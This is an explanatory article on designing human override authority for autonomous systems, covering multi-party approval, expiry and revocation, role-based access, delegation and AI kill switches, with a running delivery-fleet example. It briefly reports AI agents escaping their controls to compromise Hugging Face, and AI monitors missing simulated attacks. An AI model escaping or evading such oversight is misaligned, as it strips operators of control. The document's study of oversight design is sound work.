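# Multi-party authorization, time limits and immediate revocation for human override authority in autonomous systems

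## What override authority is and how it goes wrong

Override authority is the recognised right to stop, redirect or reconfigure an autonomous system. An autonomous system is a machine or program that chooses and carries out its own actions for some time without a person approving each one. Examples include driverless taxis, crewless ships, some weapons, trading algorithms and AI agents (programs that pursue a goal over many steps). An override occurs when a person makes the system do something other than what it would have done. The organisations that run such systems usually keep some way to do this.

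Override authority is itself a hazard, because a person who can halt a vehicle in an emergency can also halt it out of spite, and so can a thief with that person's password. Multi-party authorization limits the danger by requiring a set number of people to approve an override before it takes effect. A time limit ends a person's authority at a set moment unless someone renews it, and revocation withdraws it sooner. Most of the difficulty in the subject arises because any of these rules can also delay or stop someone who needs to act at once.

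An automatic safeguard is not an override, because no person acts. John McDermid's *Human control of AI and autonomy* (University of York, 2019) describes the "automated off switch" in stock markets, which suspends trading in a share when its price leaves a defined range. A person who changes the range or lifts the suspension does perform an override. Advice is harder to classify. The trucking company Aurora told the Office of Senator Ed Markey that its remote specialists can make suggestions to a truck but cannot drive it, and that the truck follows a suggestion only if it can find a safe way to do so. The truck makes the final decision, but a specialist who lied about a road closure might still send it somewhere it should not go.

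The example from here on is a hypothetical delivery company that runs 200 driverless vehicles in one city. Six operators watch the vehicles from a control room, two supervisors oversee the operators, and one safety officer is responsible for the safety of the whole operation. When all six operators are working, there is one for every 33 vehicles. This is a realistic ratio, since Waymo (2026), the robotaxi firm, reported about 70 remote assistance agents on duty at any time for 3,000 vehicles, or one for every 43.

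### The right to override and the ability to do it

Suppose the company's rules allow only a supervisor to stop the whole fleet, but the button on the console works for anyone who has logged in. Every operator then has the ability to stop 200 vehicles without the right to do so. Conversely, a supervisor who has forgotten a password has the right to stop the fleet but not the ability.

Wu, Wang and Zhang (2026), in *Who Can Make the Action Happen?*, define this ability precisely. They call it "execution authority", using "authority" for any effective power, legitimate or not. A group X has execution authority over an action *a*, written EA(X, *a*), when its members can bring *a* about without needing a decision from anyone outside the group. The group is minimal when no smaller part of it could do the same. The definition is useful because it counts every route to the action, including software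 updates, credential recovery and maintenance access, as well as the route set out in the rules.

If the delivery company requires both supervisors to approve a fleet-wide stop but lets either of them create new supervisor accounts, one supervisor can approve the stop twice. The smallest group that can order the stop then has one member, not the two the rules require. Wu and colleagues, who work for the security vendor Havenlon, found a milder version of this problem in a model of Havenlon's own protocol. The ordinary route to a protected action needs five independently controlled parties, but a route through certificate replacement needs only three.

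The right to override a system does not guarantee the ability to do so precisely, as a large-scale case showed in June 2026. On June 12 the US Commerce Department ordered the AI company Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from its two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Rozenshtein (2026) writes in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* that Commerce had a plausible legal basis for the order, but Anthropic could carry it out only crudely. It could not reliably sort its users by nationality, so within hours it withdrew both models from everyone. According to the law firm HSF Kramer (2026), the government allowed a limited set of vetted users back onto Mythos 5 on June 26 and lifted the controls on both models on June 30.

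By then, much of the public argument over AI "kill switches" concerned who would use them. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, asked in September whether the law should require companies to have such a switch and let a third party verify it, as Constantin (2026) reported in *Anthropic's Jack Clark*. A bill to require one was already before Congress. Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji (2026), in *AI Kill Switches*, note that "intervention owners", who need not be the system's developer, have technical control, while some proposals would let government officials give the order. Klaassen and Frazier (2026), in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, complained in October that nobody had settled who would activate the switch, what it would shut off or when that would be justified. Opponents think the switch itself is the danger, as in the Washington Examiner's *An 'AI kill switch' won't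 stop doomsday. It will cause it*.

### The kinds of override

*Harnessing Embodied Agents* (2026), a paper on AI-driven robots, distinguishes five modes of human authority: approval before an action, approval only in high-risk situations, interruption at any time, direct takeover, and review afterwards. Review afterwards falls outside the definition of an override because it changes nothing at the moment of action. The list also omits the powers to change the system's rules and to restart it, both of which matter a great deal for misuse. A fuller list has six powers: stopping the system, taking manual control, vetoing a single action, permitting an action the system has blocked, changing the operating rules, and restarting the system.

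Stop commands vary in scope. *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (Scribner, 2026) reports that Salesforce's MuleSoft sells an "Agent Kill Switch" that can halt one request, one session, one agent or a company's entire account. Feldgoise and colleagues warn that a broader stop may do more collateral damage. Stopping can also make things worse, for example when a delivery vehicle obeys its operator and halts on a level crossing. McDermid notes that some systems must keep running until they reach a state of minimum risk. A car may need a few tens of seconds to pull over, and a ship may need several days to reach port.

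An override can switch a system to a tested fallback instead of turning it off. In *Right-to-Override for Critical Urban Control Systems*, Mushkani (2025) simulated traffic signals that return to fixed timings when overridden, with a pedestrian phase in every cycle. The median wait for pedestrians fell from 90.4 to 55.9 seconds, while the mean delay for vehicles rose by 6 seconds. The data were synthetic, so the figures are weak evidence about any real city.

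Taking manual control is more demanding for the human. McDermid lists time, knowledge and skill as conditions, and adds that skill fades when people rarely use it. Firms sometimes deliberately limit this power. Some of Waymo's US staff can prompt a stopped car to move forward at 2 mph to leave a travel lane, and the company told Congress that it had never used this ability in on-road operations, according to Reuters' *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* (2026).

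A veto blocks one action and leaves the system running. Wu and colleagues stress that an action refused at one checkpoint can still go ahead through a maintenance channel or a second command path. A permission allows an action that the system's rules would otherwise block. For example, an operator might let a delivery vehicle cross a solid line to get around a fallen tree. Wrongly vetoing a manoeuvre would probably make a parcel late, while wrongly permitting one would let the vehicle do what the rule was meant to prevent.

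Changing the rules reaches further than any of these, because it alters decisions that nobody has thought about yet. California's Department of Motor Vehicles did this to Waymo from outside the company when it barred Waymo's cars from the state's freeways from November 11, 2026, after what it called "recurring incursions" into active construction zones (Paoletto, 2026, *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*). The cars kept driving elsewhere under a new limit.

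Restarting should be listed separately because the person authorized to stop a system is often the wrong person to decide that it is fit to run again. The California DMV's freeway restriction stays in place until Waymo corrects the problems, according to KQED's *'Hazard to Public Safety': California DMV Restricts Waymo Freeway Operations*. Similarly, a control-room operator who is allowed to stop a vehicle on a hunch should perhaps need stronger grounds to restart it.

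A wrongful rule change can do harm for longer than a wrongful stop because it is harder to notice. If an operator at the delivery company stops all 200 vehicles for no good reason, everybody knows within a minute. Streets clog, an ambulance may have to go round, and customers complain, but the harm mostly ends when someone restarts the fleet. If the operator instead reduces the distance that the vehicles keep from cyclists, nothing visible happens. All 200 vehicles drive a little closer on every trip, through every later shift, until someone finds the setting or a vehicle hits somebody.

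This difference bears on how much checking each power can stand. A rule change can usually wait ten minutes for a second signature, because the old rule was presumably tolerable ten minutes ago. A stop often can't wait. (There are exceptions both ways. A newly discovered software fault may need a rule change at once, and a stop as broad as the June withdrawal of Anthropic's models can cut off a great many people for weeks.)

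### Misuse and the missed override

Overrides can be misused or missed, and rules that guard against one problem tend to make the other more likely. Misuse is overriding a system without authority, beyond the authority granted, or for an improper purpose. A missed override is one that was needed but that nobody made in time.

Suppose the delivery company requires an operator to get a supervisor's approval before stopping even one vehicle, and the approval takes 40 seconds. A spiteful operator could no longer stop a vehicle alone. But a vehicle travelling at 40 km/h covers about 440 metres in that time, which could take it into a closed road it has failed to detect. Removing the requirement would shorten the delay but let the spiteful operator act alone again. Expiry and revocation involve a similar trade-off. They limit misuse, but they can also block a legitimate override if an operator's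 authority lapses during an incident or a supervisor revokes the wrong person's.

A rule can also shift the balance by changing what happens when people hesitate. After AI agents escaped their controls and compromised the AI platform Hugging Face, OpenAI rewrote its response procedure. Scribner reports that an automated monitor now alerts staff, who must pause the activity unless they identify a false alarm within 30 minutes, so doubt leads to a pause. OpenAI accepts some needless pauses in exchange for fewer missed ones, and it says its current monitoring would have paged the security team more than a day before the breach. Half an hour may be tolerable for that kind of intrusion, but it would be too long to be useful for a vehicle.

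Mark Nitzberg of the University of California, Berkeley goes further in an interview with Hall in *What even is an AI kill switch?* He suggests that data-centre chips could require a message from the authorities every minute and stop working without it. Anyone able to jam the message could then shut the system down too.

Some overrides are missed for reasons that removing the second signature would not fix. Sometimes nobody knows that anything is wrong. Scribner reports that in Anthropic's own tests, monitoring failed to catch half of 40 simulated attacks in any of ten trials, and caught only eight of them every time. Sometimes the person on duty cannot judge the case. Mirsky, Sreedharan and colleagues (2026), in *Open Challenges and Opportunities in Human-Agent Systems*, observe that passing a decision to a human achieves little if that human lacks context, time or expertise, and that repeated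 requests for approval wear people down. Sometimes the person is unwilling to intervene. Michael Vermeer of the RAND Corporation told Hall that shutting down a system has competitive and operational costs, so companies have little incentive to use a kill switch even where building one is trivial.

### Routes to misuse

The delivery company's console can be misused in several ways. A malicious insider is an operator or supervisor who has genuine authority but misuses it, perhaps because of a grudge or a bribe. An outsider with stolen credentials can act under an operator's name, and the system cannot detect the difference. An authorized person can also be coerced by a threat, or by an order from a boss they do not dare refuse. Finally, authority can outlast its purpose, as when an operator moves to the billing department and the old login still works. This can happen without anyone intending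 harm, but a thief or a resentful former employee could then use the leftover access.

An honest mistake is still misuse if it exceeds the operator's authority. An operator who means to stop vehicle 117 but stops the whole fleet has exceeded that authority, while one who stops vehicle 117 after misjudging a shadow has made an error within it. Outsiders can find it hard to tell bad judgement from bad intent. In Rozenshtein's account of the dispute over Anthropic's models, the government spoke of a grave security flaw, while the company spoke of minor vulnerabilities that other public models shared. Whether the order looks prudent or abusive depends on who had the facts right.

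Remote work makes failure by some of these routes more likely. Senator Markey, whose inquiry covered seven autonomous vehicle companies, worries that remote agents, some of them overseas, could create safety, national security and privacy risks, according to Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026). The three safeguards apply to some of the five routes much more than to others.

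| Route to misuse | Second approver | Expiry time | Revocation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious insider | Blocks a lone insider; fails if the two collude | Shortens the period in which the insider can act | Works once someone suspects the insider |
| Stolen credentials | Forces the thief to obtain two sets | Makes an old stolen credential worthless | Works once someone notices the theft |
| Coercion | Adds a person to threaten; fails if both fear the same boss | Leaves fewer people worth threatening at any hour | Works only if someone can raise the alarm |
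| Authority that outlived its purpose | Helps if the approver knows that the person has moved on | Removes it without anyone having to remember | Removes it if somebody remembers |
| Honest mistake | Catches it if the approver checks independently | Does almost nothing | Prevents a repeat |

The entries describe what each safeguard could do in principle. The second approver looks strongest, but it also depends most on a condition that is easy to lose, which is that the two people are independent of each other. Two supervisors reading the same faulty display can make the same mistake, and McDermid warns that a human whose only knowledge comes from the system itself may end up simply clicking "OK".

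Expiry and revocation end a person's authority but don't undo the overrides that person has already made. If on Monday an operator reduces the distance vehicles keep from cyclists, and on Tuesday the operator loses all authority, the vehicles will still pass too close until someone with the right to change the rule restores the previous distance.

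## Roles and chains of authority

Most organisations attach permissions to jobs rather than to individual people. Under role-based access control, a role such as "operator" has a set of permissions, and people are assigned roles. When an operator moves to the billing department, the company removes that role and the employee loses all the permissions that came with it. If the delivery company set permissions separately for each employee and each vehicle, its nine people and 200 vehicles would require 1,800 decisions for every kind of override, and somebody would have to revisit 200 of them whenever an operator left.

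Ravi Sandhu, David Ferraiolo and Richard Kuhn proposed a standard model of role-based access control in 2000. Its core consists of two lists, one pairing people with roles and the other pairing roles with permissions. An operator may stop vehicle 117 if any of their roles carries permission to stop it.

Separation of duties restricts the first list. The company names a set of conflicting roles and a number *n*, and nobody may hold *n* or more roles from that set. If the set contains "proposes rule changes" and "approves rule changes", and *n* is 2, then no one can do both. Businesses separated duties before computers existed, because a clerk who both orders goods and signs for their delivery can record deliveries that never happened. David Clark and David Wilson brought the practice into computer security in 1987.

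A looser form lets a person hold both roles but use only one at a time. That helps a small company, but someone could propose a change on Monday in one role and approve it on Tuesday in the other, unless the software also checks that the proposer and approver are different people.

### Who may do what in the delivery fleet

The table below gives one reasonable assignment for the company. It adds two people to the nine in the control-room hierarchy: a system administrator, who maintains the software and login accounts, and an auditor, who reports to the company's board.

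| Role | Stop | Take control | Change rules | Restart | Audit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operator | Any single vehicle | Any single vehicle, at low speed | No | No | No |
| Supervisor | One vehicle or the whole fleet | Any single vehicle, at low speed | Proposes | Single vehicles | No |
| Safety officer | One vehicle or the whole fleet | No | Approves | The whole fleet | No |
| System administrator | No | No | Installs approved changes | No | No |
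| Auditor | No | No | No | No | Reads all logs |

Any of the nine people in the hierarchy can stop a vehicle without a second person's approval, but changing a rule takes two people, and restarting a vehicle requires a more senior role than stopping one. The auditor can stop a vehicle but has no other override power, because an auditor who performed overrides would eventually have to review their own.

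The roles in the table are hard to staff around the clock. Two supervisors working 40 hours each cover at most 80 of the 168 hours in a week, which leaves at least 88 hours when nobody in the control room could stop the whole fleet or restart a single vehicle. The company could train some operators as supervisors and let each use only one role per shift, which is the looser form of separation. It could also let the safety officer pass the approval power to a deputy at night, though delegation creates its own problems.

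### Who can actually make the change

The table records formal authority, and the system administrator appears almost powerless by that measure. Whether the administrator is actually powerless depends on who holds execution authority, the effective power to make an action happen. The framework that Wu and colleagues published in August 2026 includes a procedure for determining who holds it.

The analyst starts with one concrete action and lists every way it could happen, official or not, then notes which trust domains must cooperate for each. A trust domain is a set of people or components under common control. Three approvers count as one domain if a single administrator can issue all their credentials.

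Req(*w*) is the set of domains that route *w* requires. A group X has execution authority over action *a* if Req(*w*) ⊆ X for at least one feasible route *w*. To find the minimal coalitions, the analyst lists the required sets and deletes every set that contains a smaller one. Each remaining coalition can bring about the action and needs all its members to do so.

Suppose the action is to cut the distance that all 200 vehicles keep from cyclists from 1.5 metres to 1 metre. The company's chart names two approvers, a supervisor and the safety officer. A search of the company's systems turns up four routes:

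1. A supervisor proposes the change and the safety officer approves it. This requires {supervisor, safety officer}.
2. The administrator sends the vehicles a software update that contains the new distance. This requires {administrator}.
3. The administrator resets both approvers' passwords and approves the change in their names. This requires {administrator}.
4. A supervisor proposes the change, and the administrator resets the safety officer's password to approve it. This requires {supervisor, administrator}.

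The last set contains {administrator}, so it isn't minimal. The minimal coalitions are {supervisor, safety officer} and {administrator}. The chart correctly shows that a supervisor can't make the change alone, but it omits that the administrator can. Wu and colleagues analyze a similar case with a device that signs digital documents. Signing normally requires two domains, but an administrator who installs maintenance firmware can produce the signature alone.

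Forbidding the administrator to do this would change the formal rules but not the coalitions. Under the framework's four tests, a barrier is real only if the administrator cannot alter the two-person rule, supply both approvals, switch the rule off, or go around it. At the delivery company, the administrator can supply both approvals by resetting passwords and can go around the rule through updates. Fixing only one of these problems would achieve little, because the administrator could still use the other.

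The company could give both approvers hardware keys that the administrator cannot reissue, and have the vehicles reject any update that the safety officer has not signed. If the administrator also cannot replace the vehicle software that checks the signature, the minimal coalitions become {supervisor, safety officer} and {administrator, safety officer}.

No change can now happen without the safety officer. This protects against a rogue administrator, but it also blocks an urgent fix if a dangerous software fault appears while the safety officer is on a plane. A spare key in a safe would help, but it would also give anyone who can open the safe a new way to make changes. Wu and colleagues accept that concentrating power can be proportionate when an organisation needs the system to stay available, and their method only makes that concentration visible.

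The auditor's role needs the same scrutiny. Wu and colleagues distinguish execution authority from "evidence authority", the power to produce, preserve or suppress the record of what happened. If the administrator can shorten the distance and then delete the log entry, an honest auditor will find nothing wrong. Copying each entry to storage the administrator cannot alter would prevent this.

For an emergency stop, the analysis must instead identify who or what could prevent it, because the company wants many small groups to be able to stop a vehicle. If every stop command passes through the login server, the administrator can block all nine people at once, and so can a power failure in the server room. A stop button that bypasses the server would remove that weakness, but anyone who walked into the control room could press it.

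The method covers only the routes on its list, so it cannot find an undocumented maintenance port. It also does not estimate how likely two people are to collude. Wu and colleagues demonstrate it on constructed cases and on a model of their own firm's protocol, so their results do not show how many routes an ordinary company's staff would miss.

### When two orders conflict

An authority chain is the ordered line of people or bodies to which disputes go. It is needed even when the table is accurate, because two people who are both entitled to act may give opposite orders. The chain is of little use if the parties have to consult it during the emergency, as an air accident in 2002 showed.

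On the night of July 1, 2002, a Russian Tupolev passenger jet and a DHL cargo Boeing were converging at 36,000 feet near Überlingen in southern Germany. The controller in Zurich was working two stations alone while a colleague rested. He noticed the conflict late and told the Tupolev to descend. About seven seconds later, the two aircraft's collision-avoidance systems, which coordinate by radio, ordered the Tupolev to climb and the Boeing to descend.

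The Boeing's crew obeyed their onboard system, while the Tupolev's crew obeyed the controller, who repeated his instruction. Both aircraft descended and collided 36 seconds after the onboard orders, killing all 71 people aboard.

According to the German accident investigators' 2004 report, the Tupolev's co-pilot pointed out that the onboard system was ordering a climb, and a senior pilot answered that the controller was guiding them down. The Tupolev's operating manual supported the senior pilot, because it put the controller's instructions first and treated the onboard system as an additional aid. Other guidance put the onboard system first. The investigators found the international rules incomplete and partly contradictory. The controller could not resolve the conflict because his screen did not show the onboard system's orders.

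Either source of orders would probably have prevented the collision by itself. If both crews had followed their onboard systems, the aircraft would have missed each other. The collision happened at about 34,900 feet, so if the Boeing had had no such system and had stayed level, it would have passed roughly 1,100 feet above the Tupolev. The danger came from two safeguards working at once without settled rules for which took priority.

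In January 2001, two Japan Airlines jets nearly collided after one crew followed a controller's instruction that contradicted the onboard collision-avoidance system. Despite this warning, the International Civil Aviation Organization, the UN agency that sets aviation rules, did not clarify which instruction takes priority until 2003. Pilots must now follow the onboard system even when it contradicts the controller, and a controller must not try to redirect an aircraft once its crew reports that they are following the system.

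The Überlingen collision is weak evidence that machines should generally prevail over people, because the collision-avoidance system does one narrow job and coordinates directly with the other aircraft, which few autonomous systems can do. The case for deciding precedence beforehand applies much better to other systems, because people can't usefully debate who has authority in 36 seconds.

The delivery company could adopt the rule that a stop order from anyone overrides any order to move, until someone with authority to restart the vehicle does so. Operators can apply this rule without knowing who outranks whom. It needs an exception for places where stopping is dangerous, so that a vehicle on a level crossing drives clear before stopping. It also doesn't help when two people are trying to steer. In that case, the software should accept commands from only one console at a time.

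### Ships: one master at a time

The clearest recent example comes from shipping, where the International Maritime Organization (IMO), the UN's shipping agency, adopted a safety code for autonomous ships in May 2026. The code is printed in the IMO's *Report of the Maritime Safety Committee on Its 111th Session* (2026). It took effect on July 1 and is non-mandatory for cargo ships of 500 gross tonnage or more, according to the U.S. Coast Guard (2026).

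Every ship under the code has a human master, who is responsible for it in all modes of operation and must have the means to intervene. The master may work from a remote operations centre, a control room away from the ship, but has to be aboard if anyone else is. The ship's safety procedures must also preserve the master's "overriding authority", an old shipping principle that lets a captain put safety ahead of the owner's wishes. The master therefore has the final say in a safety dispute with a remote operator or the company's managers.

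Under the handover rules, several masters may serve on one voyage, but only one may be responsible at a time. A new master must have enough time to understand the situation before taking over. The ship must never be controllable from two places at once, and both the ship and the centre must show where it is being controlled from. These rules address the kind of confusion that arose on the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig in 2010, when crew members were unsure who was in charge.

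The master can stop the ship and must also approve any voyage plan, or change to one, before the navigation system uses it. This gives the master control over the system's rules as well as its single actions. The means of override must be simple, immediate and independent of the system it overrides. If intruders compromise the remote centre, a separate mechanism must cut its link to the ship. The ship then enters a predefined fallback state, or someone takes control from elsewhere.

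Responsibility and control can conflict when a master aboard is responsible for a ship that a remote operator on land is steering. If the two disagree, the master has the formal authority, but its value depends on how quickly the override takes control back. The independence requirement is important because the remote centre could block any override command that had to pass through it.

The rule of one master per ship also doesn't limit how many ships a master can be responsible for. IMO says that regulators may need to review a centre approved for one ship before it takes on a second. But a master responsible for several ships in the same storm could be unable to give more than one of them enough attention, despite having full authority over them all.

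These rules are voluntary and only a few months old, and nobody has much experience yet of how they work. IMO's *New international framework will regulate ships* lists re-establishing a working group in December 2026 among the next steps towards binding rules.

### Driverless road vehicles in Germany

German law divides authority among more parties. Since July 2021 it has allowed driverless vehicles on public roads within approved areas. A natural person must still act as "technical supervisor" and be able to intervene in an emergency, as the law firm Luther's *Sondernewsletter Autonomes Fahren* explains.

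The 2021 act gives the supervisor two main powers. The supervisor can deactivate the vehicle at any time, after which it puts itself in a minimum-risk state, and can approve a manoeuvre that the vehicle proposes but may not make on its own. A separate 2025 ordinance covers remote steering, according to *Autonomes Fahren* (Wissenschaftliche Dienste des Deutschen Bundestages, 2026).

Under the act, the vehicle must always carry out a deactivation command, but if the supervisor orders a manoeuvre that would endanger people, it must reject the order and bring itself to a state of minimum risk. An amendment in a paper of the upper house, the Bundesrat (2021), added the vehicle's occupants to the provision on deactivation, so a passenger can stop a vehicle that the supervisor would have let continue.

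This arrangement protects people in the road from a malicious or mistaken supervisor, whereas a rule that the vehicle must always obey the human would not. Its weakness is that it relies on the vehicle to assess the danger. If a faulty sensor detects a pedestrian who isn't there, the vehicle could stay stopped in front of a fire station even though the supervisor can see that the road is clear and orders it to move.

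People and organisations outside the control room also hold powers. The vehicle's keeper, usually the company that runs it, chooses the operating area and needs official approval for it. The Bundesministerium für Digitales und Verkehr's *Autonome-Fahrzeuge-Genehmigungs-und-Betriebs-Verordnung* (2022), an ordinance that parliament last amended in May 2026, sets out the details. The keeper must prove that deactivation and the release of manoeuvres will work at all times throughout the area. It must also submit a certificate of conduct and driving records for the technical supervisor, as a check on who may hold that role.

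Kleemann and Arzt (2021) observe in *Das Gesetz zum „autonomen“ Fahren in Deutschland* that Germany's autonomous driving act places responsibility mainly on the vehicle's keeper, and that a private owner could hardly fulfil the duties. Because the keeper must ensure that someone performs the supervisor's tasks, handovers between shifts are largely the keeper's responsibility. The IMO code gives much more guidance on these handovers.

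In Germany, a company's supervisor and safety officer could not by themselves authorize its autonomous vehicles to drive closer to cyclists. The Federal Motor Transport Authority must approve any alteration to an autonomous vehicle before the altered vehicle is used, and a change to the driving software would probably count as an alteration. If a vehicle no longer meets the conditions of its permit because of an unapproved alteration, the authority must revoke the permit. It can also suspend the permit while it investigates.

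The law takes away the system administrator's right to send out the change and penalises the company afterwards, but the administrator might still be able to send it, and only technical barriers can prevent that. The German parliament's research service reports that companies have not yet introduced such vehicles in significant numbers, so there is also little practical experience by which to judge the German rules.

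### US weapons

US Department of Defense Directive 3000.09 covers weapons that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further action by an operator. Under the January 2023 version, three senior officials must approve such a weapon before formal development, and three must approve it again before the military fields it. Commanders then authorise its use, and operators activate and deactivate it.

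Weapons exempt from the senior review include operator-supervised systems that defend a crewed ship or base against attacks too fast or too numerous for people to handle. The Deputy Secretary of Defense can also waive the review in cases of urgent military need.

The directive requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but they may exercise that judgment entirely before launch. Only "operator-supervised" weapons, which the directive defines separately, must let a person halt an engagement before the damage becomes unacceptable.

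Control passes from people to the weapon at activation, within limits people have set. The weapon must complete its engagement within a time and area consistent with the commander's intentions. If it cannot, it must end the engagement or seek further input from an operator.

The directive has no special rule for an operator who wants to halt an attack that the commander wants to continue. The ordinary chain of command applies, so the commander prevails unless the order is unlawful. The opposite rule suits the delivery company, where any operator's stop overrides a supervisor's order to move. A military commander may have good reason to prefer the ordinary chain of command, since a frightened operator who switches off an interceptor could leave a whole ship undefended. But the person watching the weapon most closely may then see a mistake and have no authority to stop it.

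## Delegating override authority

To delegate is to deliberately pass some or all of one's authority to another person or to a software agent. The delivery company's only safety officer approves every rule change, so somebody else must be able to approve changes while the officer sleeps or travels. For example, before an overnight flight, the officer might want one of the two supervisors to stand in until the plane lands.

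### What a delegation has to settle

The right to use a power does not automatically include the right to delegate it. The company might let the safety officer delegate approvals but forbid operators to delegate control of vehicles, because it has trained and vetted each operator. Germany's certificate of conduct for technical supervisors would likewise be pointless if a supervisor could delegate the job to someone without one.

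A safety officer who delegates override authority to a supervisor during an overnight flight must decide which powers to include. Authority to approve any rule change is far more than the supervisor is likely to need for one night, so the grant might cover only speed limits in bad weather. It should also state when it ends, whether the safety officer can still approve changes from the plane, and whether the supervisor may delegate the authority to a colleague.

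A record of the delegation should state who gave the authority, who received it, its limits and the earlier grant it came from. Each action taken under the delegation should refer to that record. *The Agent Operating System (AOS)* (Sharma and Shah, 2026), which proposes an architecture for AI agents, points out that a log can contain every call a program made without showing which calls it made under a particular delegation. People's actions can be just as hard to trace. If the supervisor restarts 40 vehicles one after another that night, the auditor needs to know whether the supervisor was using the ordinary power to restart single vehicles or a delegated power to restart the fleet.

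### Sharing a power or giving it away

Override authority can be delegated through a shared grant, which lets both the giver and the receiver hold it, or through a transfer, which takes it away from the giver. A master's responsibility for an autonomous ship passes by transfer. A transfer prevents two people from giving contradictory orders, but it can leave nobody in charge, for example if a safety officer transfers the approval power to a supervisor who then falls ill. A shared grant avoids that gap, but a thief could then gain the authority by stealing either person's credentials.

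*Delegation Rights* (Zhang and Xu, 2026), an economics paper about AI agents that operate people's online accounts, defines delegation as distinct from transfer. In its definition, the account holder can withdraw the agent's authority, the agent cannot exceed the holder's own permissions, and the agent represents the holder but does not become the account's owner.

Texting someone a password meets almost none of the requirements for delegating override authority. If a safety officer texts a password to a supervisor, the supervisor receives all of the officer's powers, the log attributes the supervisor's actions to the officer, and the only way to withdraw the authority is to change the password.

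Zhang and Xu also ask who should decide whether an account holder may use an agent at all. In their model, a platform that can veto any agent discourages people from investing in useful ones, while an unrestricted right to use agents leads to too little investment in safety, because other people bear some of the harm. They favour protecting access only for agents that meet a verifiable standard. Their simulations illustrate the model and do not estimate real costs. Still, platform control is the better option in the model where harm to third parties dominates, as it probably does for a control room whose mistakes can harm cyclists.

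### The narrowing rule

A delegate should never receive more authority than the giver has. To state this precisely, write a grant as G = (P, S, B, T), where P is the set of permitted actions, S is the set of vehicles they apply to, B is the budget (the number of times the holder may use the grant) and T is the end time. A child grant G′ = (P′, S′, B′, T′) is valid only if it meets all four conditions:

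P′ ⊆ P, S′ ⊆ S, B′ ≤ R, T′ ≤ T

Here R is what remains of the parent's budget after the giver's own uses and any budgets already passed to others. Sharma and Shah require the same kind of narrowing in their architecture, where a delegated scope may not exceed its parent's.

For example, a supervisor may make up to 20 restarts in total across vehicles 1 to 100 until 06:00. The supervisor has already used eight restarts and delegated seven to one operator, which leaves five (R = 5). The supervisor now makes a grant to a second operator.

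| Condition | A child grant that fails it | What the condition prevents |
|---|---|---|
| P′ ⊆ P | Permission to change the vehicles' speed limits | The operator gains a power that the supervisor's grant never contained |
| S′ ⊆ S | Permission to restart vehicle 117 | The operator restarts a vehicle that the other supervisor has kept off the road |
| B′ ≤ R | Ten restarts | The supervisor turns 20 restarts into 120 by giving 20 to each of six operators |
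| T′ ≤ T | An end time of 08:00 | The operator keeps restarting vehicles for two hours after the supervisor's authority has ended |

If every link in a chain meets these conditions, the last grant cannot exceed the first, so the company can check each grant against only the one directly above it.

It is easy to make a mistake when checking that a child grant stays within its parent grant. For example, a supervisor's grant might allow them to stop all 200 vehicles but steer only the first 100. If the software stores this grant as one list of actions (stop, steer) and one list of vehicles (1 to 200), a child grant to steer vehicle 117 passes both subset tests, even though the supervisor cannot steer that vehicle. Comparing pairs of actions and vehicles avoids the error.

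Some limits are also hard to compare. In *Overlaying Governance*, Ibrahim and Li (2026) note that narrowing requires an ordering of scopes, and that the ordering differs from one field to another. A limit of 50 vehicles is clearly narrower than a limit of 100. But if the safety officer delegates only the power to make vehicles "more cautious", then before the software can check that limit, somebody has to decide whether a wider gap from cyclists is more cautious when it pushes the vehicle towards oncoming traffic.

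Budgets suit restarts much better than stops, because an operator with a budget of five emergency stops would be unable to stop a sixth vehicle.

### Passing authority further

Ibrahim and Li of Huawei model delegation to AI agents as a graph of relationships. They distinguish full delegation, which has no constraints, from delegation limited by scope, conditions, time or the number of times agents may pass it on. They also include group delegation, which is valid only if several people authorize it.

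In their model, an agent can use a resource only if it has an active session in the right context and a chain of delegations leads back to a human who is allowed to use that resource. At the delivery company, an operator might let a dispatch agent reroute vehicles in the northern district for one hour. The dispatch agent could pass part of the work to a mapping agent, which would also be acting for the operator. The software checks the chain at each request, so both agents lose their access when the hour ends.

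By default, authority passes all the way down the chain. The operator can forbid this by setting the permitted number of onward steps to zero. Ibrahim and Li support the model with formal proofs and speed tests on large synthetic data sets. The proofs concern whether the software enforces the rules as written, not whether the rules reduce misuse in a real organisation.

*Federated Single-Agent Robotics* (Qin, Luan and colleagues, 2026) takes a more restrictive approach to fleets of robots. For every request between robots, its model, FSAR, separately records whether one robot may ask, whether the other may carry out the task, whether the request may override the other robot's schedule, and whether the event must go into an audit log. When a delivery robot asks a second robot to open a secured door, the values are (1, 1, 0, 1), so the delivery robot may ask, the second robot may open the door,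 and the event must be logged, but the request cannot force the second robot to abandon another job.

The override setting has four levels: none, soft priority, hard pre-emption and emergency only. It sets one robot's priority for another robot's time, which is narrower than a human's authority to stop a vehicle. A request can't relax the safety policies of the robot that performs the task.

FSAR does not treat delegation as transitive. If vehicle 12 may ask vehicle 40 to take its parcels, and vehicle 40 may ask a depot robot to load them, vehicle 12 still may not command the depot robot. The fleet software must approve each link separately. This rule concerns whether the first robot may command the last, while Ibrahim and Li's default concerns whether the last agent may act for the first person, so a company could sensibly want both.

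Qin and colleagues simulated five scenarios, with 100 runs for each of three designs. They counted an authority conflict whenever two or more parties claimed authority over the same action. FSAR averaged 1.04 conflicts per run, compared with 3.79 for a central controller and 8.11 for a design that split each robot into four agents. FSAR completed about as many tasks as the central controller (93% versus 94%) but took longer to reassign a failed task (3.0 seconds versus 2.1). In a separate test, removing FSAR's trust checks raised conflicts from 1.18 to 1.65 per run and task completion from 95% to 97%.

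These results are weak evidence for FSAR. Qin and colleagues built both rival designs themselves, and they acknowledge that the large differences partly follow from how the designs work. Their measure of clear responsibility also counts a decision against the central controller when the log names the controller, because they say the controller only relayed it. The scenarios cover robots' requests and faults, but not people abusing their access.

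FSAR also lets a robot finish a task if it loses authority for that task partway through. That may be fine for opening a door, but a vehicle heading into a closed road needs a stop command that works mid-task.

### The confused deputy

A program can misuse its authority on a caller's behalf even when every permission was properly granted. Hardy (1988), in *The Confused Deputy*, described a case at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Tymshare's compiler, a program that turns source code into runnable code, let users name a file to receive debugging output. The compiler could also write to a system billing file that ordinary users could not change. When a user named the billing file as the destination, the compiler overwrote the billing data.

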